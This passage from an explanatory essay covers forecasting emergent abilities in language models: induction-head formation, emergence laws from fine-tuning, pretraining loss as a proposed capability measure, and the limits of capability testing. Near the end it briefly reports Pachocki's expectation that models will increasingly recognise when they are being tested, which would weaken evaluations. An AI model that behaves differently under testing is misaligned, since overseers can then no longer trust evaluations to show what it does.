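A third experiment used nine artificial languages that differed in how each token depended on the one before. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no head reached a high attention score no matter how much the text repeated, though other measures showed partial copying. Near the dividing line, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one language, which had categories of similar words and, like natural languages, a few very common words and many rare ones.

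A researcher who knows the batch size, the context length and these properties of the text can therefore predict fairly well, before training starts, whether and when induction heads will form. Such predictions became possible only after Olsson and colleagues had found the heads and worked out how to score them. The formula would not have led anyone in 2019 to look for induction heads, or to expect that one of them would also match words with their translations.

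### Forecasts from smaller models

Researchers can look for early signs of an ability in smaller models even when nobody knows the circuit behind it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started from tasks on which existing models did no better than chance when given a few examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models acquired the ability at a smaller size than models that only saw examples in the prompt.

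This makes the threshold visible early. Suppose, as an invented example, that to gain an ability a model needs 1 unit of computing power for pretraining if it is then fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 2 units with 1,000 examples and 4 units with 100. The trend suggests 8 units with 10 examples, and a forecaster can make that prediction before anyone has trained a model with more than 4. Snell and colleagues fitted similar curves, which they call emergence laws, on four tests, including the MMLU exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power as those used to fit the curves would have the ability.

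The two largest GPT-3 models differed by a factor of 13 in size and trained on the same amount of text, so a method that predicts only a factor of four ahead would not have predicted the larger model's abilities from the smaller one. The method also doesn't work in every case, and it needs a set of examples of the ability in question.

The method fits the selection account quite well. Fine-tuning replaces the next-token loss on general text with a loss that rewards one task directly. If a little fine-tuning is enough to produce the capability, most of the necessary parts were probably there already, and pretraining had done little to reward combining them. But gradient descent could also be building the missing parts during fine-tuning, and we can't tell which from the accuracy of the forecast.

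Predicting which run will acquire an ability is even harder. Zhao and colleagues could say how the odds changed with size but not which seeds would succeed, and in Yang's experiment the ranking of features after 5% of training did not determine most of their final order.

### Total loss is easier to forecast than any one ability

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. The figures are average losses per token, also called log-perplexities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI companies use this measure to agree on limits to their progress.

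Pachocki matches levels of loss with abilities, but he drew up the list after the abilities had appeared. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning steps. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities would appear at those levels, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level.

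Like the threshold of 2.2 in Du's experiment, these levels are hard to apply to other models, because loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If one model splits a file into 100 tokens with a loss of 0.90 per token, a second model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 90 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the gain in mathematics, because nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

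Even the total loss can surprise forecasters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, excluding its internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years.

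As in the quantization model, learning a single ability barely changes the average loss. Suppose one token in a million depends on the ability, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by about 0.000005.

Broad gains in ability can also leave the loss almost unchanged. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

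| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

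Broad indexes can also diverge. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four measures of progress and finds that three sped up around the time companies introduced models trained to reason. The fourth, from a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, continued on its earlier linear trend. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have focused on tasks of that kind. If so, a forecaster would need to know what the later stages of training will reward as well as how low the pretraining loss will go.

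### Abilities nobody thought to test for

All these forecasts start from an ability that somebody has named. Pachocki expects further important abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, a model at 0.69 would come a little over five months after one at 0.76, which gives a rough date for these unknown abilities.

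A laboratory cannot test every possible ability, since the 101 skills on the Skill-Mix list alone form about 79 million groups of five. It could test a random sample of the groups, and if the model failed on all 300 groups in a sample, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that the model could combine the skills in fewer than 1% of all the groups. The model might still be able to combine the skills in nearly 800,000 groups, and the sample would not include any skill missing from the list.

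The selection account narrows the search for unspecified capabilities somewhat, because it implies that they should share components with something the training criterion rewards. Researchers could start with a circuit they understand and look for other abilities its parts could support. The previous-token head is an encouraging example, since it contributes to copying and also helps a small Pythia model distinguish the meanings of "lamb". But shared parts only make an ability more likely, and superposition can make them a hindrance. Researchers also have no full list of a large model's components.

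A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss but very different scores, so a good deal of what a pretrained model could do, or could easily learn to do, may not show until someone trains it differently. Briefly fine-tuning a model on a suspected ability, as Snell and colleagues did, would be a more sensitive test than prompting. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make ordinary tests less reliable.

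Researchers could still use the account to make a forecast. Before training a larger model, they would pick tasks that the current model fails and that nobody intends to train for, and divide them into those whose solutions seem to reuse its known circuits and those whose solutions do not. They would match the two groups for difficulty and for how often similar problems occur in the training text, then publish the list. If the larger model, trained from several seeds, acquired the first group no more often than the second, that result would seriously weaken the by-product explanation. No published study seems to have tried this.
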